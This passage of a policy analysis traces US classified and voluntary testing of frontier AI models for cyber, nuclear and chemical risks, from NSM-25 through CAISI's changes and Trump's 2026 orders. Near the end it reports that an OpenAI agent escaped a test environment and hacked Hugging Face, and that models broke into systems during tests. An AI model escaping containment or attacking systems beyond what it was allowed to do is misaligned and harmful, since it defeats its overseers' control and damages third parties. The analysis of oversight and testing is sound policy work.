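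NNSA's testing led to a working safeguard. No other classified testing under the memorandum is publicly known to have done so. But neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published what the red-teaming found about Claude's knowledge of weapons. There is also no public evidence that NNSA finished an evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, as its orders required. Anthropic did not mention TRAINS in its account.

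### Cyber testing

NSA's part in the o1 test shows that by late 2024 it had people able to judge a model's hacking skills. There is less evidence of its own classified testing. Fifteen months after NSA's deadline, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the White House was still planning classified pre-release testing for the agency. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 then required NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. NSA might already have had a smaller process of its own, but if it had finished the one Biden ordered, part of the new order would have been unnecessary.

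By the summer, NSA was using powerful models on its own networks. Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, reports an example from Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner said NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours during a controlled test. The claim is secondhand, and the result reflects NSA's defenses as well as the model's abilities.

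In August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given NSA an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### Chemical and biological testing, and the reports

None of the three agencies responsible for the roadmap on chemical and biological testing has published it, and the Energy Department has not shown publicly that it set up its pilot project. Both could exist, since the work was classified.

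The one later public trace of work on chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI published in October 2026, meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It came out of a partnership with the former AISI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI. But DualChem appeared almost a year and a half after the roadmap's deadline and four months after Trump withdrew the memorandum. It is also public, whereas the roadmap was for classified tests.

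The yearly reports to the President would probably answer most of the open questions, but neither AISI nor the Energy Department has published one.

### Can outsiders judge the taskforce?

The government has published no charter, minutes or test results for TRAINS, so outsiders cannot tell how often it meets, who decides what it tests, or whether its members have ever changed a company's plans. If badly designed tests missed a dangerous ability, nobody outside the government could notice.

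Critics have made this objection most fully against the testing program Trump ordered in June 2026. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company cannot "see or contest" the classified benchmark, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Senators asked the administration whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

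TRAINS has no known power to label a company's model, so Koopman's complaint applies less to it. Liu's complaint still applies in full because undetected errors are just as possible in a voluntary test.

Secrecy also harms other researchers. After a press report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI continue "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's public work had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Legal pressure to release information has had limited success so far. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to hand over key documents on the 2026 program, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

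The reply is that publishing dangerous findings would create danger. Suppose testers find that a model gives correct advice on five of the eight steps in making a nerve agent. If a report identified those five, someone trying to make the agent would know which answers to trust, and the report would be most useful to that person while the model was still available. The UK institute seems to have been similarly cautious even in the open tests of Claude and o1, publishing its cyber scores but withholding its biology findings both times.

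This is a good reason to keep detailed results secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a charter, a list of members or a count of tests. CAISI has disclosed that it did more than 40 evaluations, and that disclosure revealed no weapons secrets. AISI's earlier work shows that much of the method can be public too. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) included the instructions for the automated grader that AISI used to judge the model's safeguards.

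For the parts that must stay secret, Liu suggests letting independent research centers with security clearances check the government's evaluation standards. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources, and would leave the final decisions with the agencies.

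## What happened to the arrangement after the change of administration?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NSM-25 had grown out of that order, but it was a separate directive and stayed in force. Its first deadlines for testing AI models, those for NSA and NNSA, were still 32 days away. Trump put NSM-25 under review along with Biden's other national security memoranda and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which ones to withdraw. The White House announced no decision on NSM-25 at the time, and it remained in effect for more than 16 months.

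All the dated testing orders in subsection 3.3 therefore came due while they were still binding but their future was uncertain. An official deciding in March 2025 whether to fund a new classified testing facility was under a presidential order to do so but had good reason to wait. This may help explain why so little of the work is visible, though secrecy could too.

### From AISI to CAISI

AISI came under pressure first. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that AISI's staff had not been invited to the summit, and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and AISI was barely a year old.

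Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. She said it did basic coordination that the whole industry needed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the cuts, if confirmed, would badly damage the government's ability to study AI safety.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, as Mitchell recalled in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), but he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

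The Commerce Department kept AISI's role as a point of contact almost unchanged. Biden had made AISI the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. In its June 2025 statement, the department said CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies, lead unclassified national security tests, and work with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

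The priorities changed more. The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. All three were in NSM-25, but the department did not mention the memorandum's fourth subject, system autonomy. It also gave CAISI new work, such as checking foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and resisting foreign regulation of American products.

The contact role now had two sources of authority, the President's memorandum and the Commerce Secretary's decision. A Commerce Secretary can direct CAISI to work with NSA but cannot require NSA to cooperate.

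Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported the arrangement. It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended that CAISI and the national security agencies build such tests together and keep them up to date. It argued that American models led the world, so their dangers previewed what adversaries would soon have. This closely matched the work of TRAINS, but the plan only made recommendations and set no deadlines for the testing.

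For most of the following year, the arrangement seemed secure. By early May 2026, TRAINS had grown to more than 10 agencies and CAISI had signed its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. The day before, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering an order that might require government clearance of new models before release.

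### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which bars using its testing section to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a benchmark and a framework for access.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defense officials.

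Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. It can also help choose "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be much earlier than the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to several banks and power companies on day 60 and to the public on day 120. The government could have access from day 30, three months before the public. The order does not specify how to count the days if a company skips the partners and releases a model straight to the public.

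The time limit was a compromise. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. BGR noted that the draft had referred directly to NIST's director, so the final version added a formal role for Lutnick but none for CAISI. The order also leaves Commerce off the list of those NSA's director must consult about which models are covered. CAISI seems to have kept some role in practice, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as playing a role in the administration's testing framework.

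The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as voluntary in form and as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. But CAISI had already evaluated unreleased models under Trump. The order's process was new because the White House supervised its design and an intelligence agency decided which models it covered.

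The order also dealt only with hacking. It did not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and did not need to at that point, because NSM-25 still covered them.

### NSPM-11

Three days later, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25, together with "associated guidance", in Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, including the Secretary of State and the national cyber director but not the Secretary of Commerce.

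NSPM-11 is mainly about the government's own use of AI. Agencies must buy the best models quickly and from several suppliers, and make sure no company can switch off or alter a system that soldiers depend on. Two of its provisions come close to the testing Biden had ordered.

Section 5(f) gave NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. The science adviser and the national cyber director would review them before any publication. These methods seem meant mostly to check whether a system is reliable and secure enough for the government to use. NSM-25 had also ordered tests of whether a commercial model could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, and a reliable, secure model could easily fail those tests.

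Section 4(c) requires the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI from theft and other threats. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming. Agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", but Trump named no office to do this, which brought back the coordination problem that a single contact was meant to solve.

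Trump gave NSA further powers the following week when he signed another memorandum, NSPM-12, that expanded its authority over the cybersecurity of the government's national security systems, as HSToday reported in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

### The taskforce's legal footing

NSM-25 did not order anyone to create TRAINS, so withdrawing the memorandum did not abolish the taskforce. But the memorandum had required several members to do the work that the taskforce coordinated, and most of those orders have no public replacement.

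| Part of the arrangement | Public basis before June 2026 | Public basis after June 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI as companies' main contact | NSM-25 and the Commerce Secretary's decision | The Commerce Secretary's decision |
| Classified cyber tests | NSM-25 | Executive Order 14409 |
| Nuclear tests | NSM-25 and the Energy Department's own powers | The Energy Department's own powers |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | NSM-25 | No presidential order |
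| Sharing results with CAISI within 30 days | NSM-25 | No presidential order |
| TRAINS itself | Agreement among its members | Agreement among its members |

The agencies keep their own powers because a president's memorandum cannot take away what Congress has given them, and section 7(a) of NSPM-11 confirms this. NIST has a mandate from Congress to work on AI standards and measurement, and the Energy Department has duties under the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies can also agree to help each other without a presidential order.

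The words "associated guidance" make the position a little less clear, but they most naturally refer to documents issued under NSM-25, especially the framework on government use of AI that the White House published the same day. A NIST press release announcing a taskforce is not guidance in that sense. The 2024 testing agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments is also hard to count as associated guidance, since officials signed it before NSM-25 existed. If TRAINS has a charter that cites the memorandum as its authority, it might need rewriting, but nobody has published such a charter.

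One practical loss was the deadline for sharing test results. If NNSA had finished testing a model on June 1, 2026, NSM-25 would have given it until July 1 to send CAISI the results, subject to classification rules. From June 5, that deadline no longer applied. NNSA's staff could still bring the results to TRAINS, and might well do so out of habit or professional interest, but if they did not, CAISI could no longer cite a presidential order requiring them to share.

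CAISI has little other formal basis for its role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law, including its role in coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. The classified annex that Trump promised within 90 days of signing NSPM-11 could contain new testing orders, but outsiders would not see them.

Neither of the June directives mentions TRAINS. The latest known official statements about it came from NIST in early May 2026, a month before Trump withdrew NSM-25, so it is unclear whether the taskforce still meets.

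### Less publishing, and a move toward the White House

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a 60-day task under the June 2 order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the sources were unnamed and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. By November, five months into the pause, the center had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

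CAISI had also lost its director. In April the administration dropped a plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher, and Chris Fall led the center instead. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader.

The new testing framework was ready on time. On August 3, a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary cyber tests, but gave no immediate details about how it would measure models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The White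 House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information.

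NSA's stated wish for access to all AI models went well beyond the voluntary access to certain models that Trump had ordered.

In late September, Trump met the leaders of several large AI companies, announced a voluntary safety pact with them and adopted "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

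Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump also made Clayton his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton's office already shared responsibility with NSA for the test methods under NSPM-11. It is not publicly known whether the force has any say over TRAINS.

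On October 12, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, before either June directive, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, described an informal arrangement in which CAISSI remained in the Commerce Department but its officials had been asked to report to a White House office.

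### The argument over who should test

The administration mainly argued that NSM-25 slowed the government down. In NSPM-11, Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept the best technology from soldiers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single vendors.

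This argument is about how the government buys and uses AI, which AISI had no say in. The fact sheet contains no objection to testing commercial models for dangerous capabilities. Trump could have withdrawn the rules on government use and kept subsection 3.3. His Action Plan had endorsed most of the subsection's approach less than a year earlier.

The case for moving the testing closer to NSA and the White House is stronger. NSA knows how real attackers work and can compare a model's abilities with secret tools and targets. Keeping a hacking benchmark secret also stops developers from training their models to pass it. The June 2 order requires protection for companies' confidential information and intellectual property, and few companies would hand over an unreleased model without that protection. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department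 showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions. TRAINS was supposed to provide that coordination, but its chair had no authority over the other members.

Among critics who have defended civilian testing, Givens valued a coordinator for the whole industry, while Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, and Mingyan Liu objected to the secrecy. Tucker reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that other lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 barely explains how agencies should protect constitutional rights when they use AI.

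The independence of the testers is harder to judge. CAISI was never legally independent, since its director answered to a Commerce Secretary whom the President could fire, but it had some distance from the agencies that use AI for defense and intelligence. That distance matters more as the government becomes a bigger customer. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, and NSA was using powerful models itself by the summer. An agency that badly wants a model has a reason to overlook its faults, or to keep quiet about a dangerous ability it finds useful. There is no public evidence that NSA has done either, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified.
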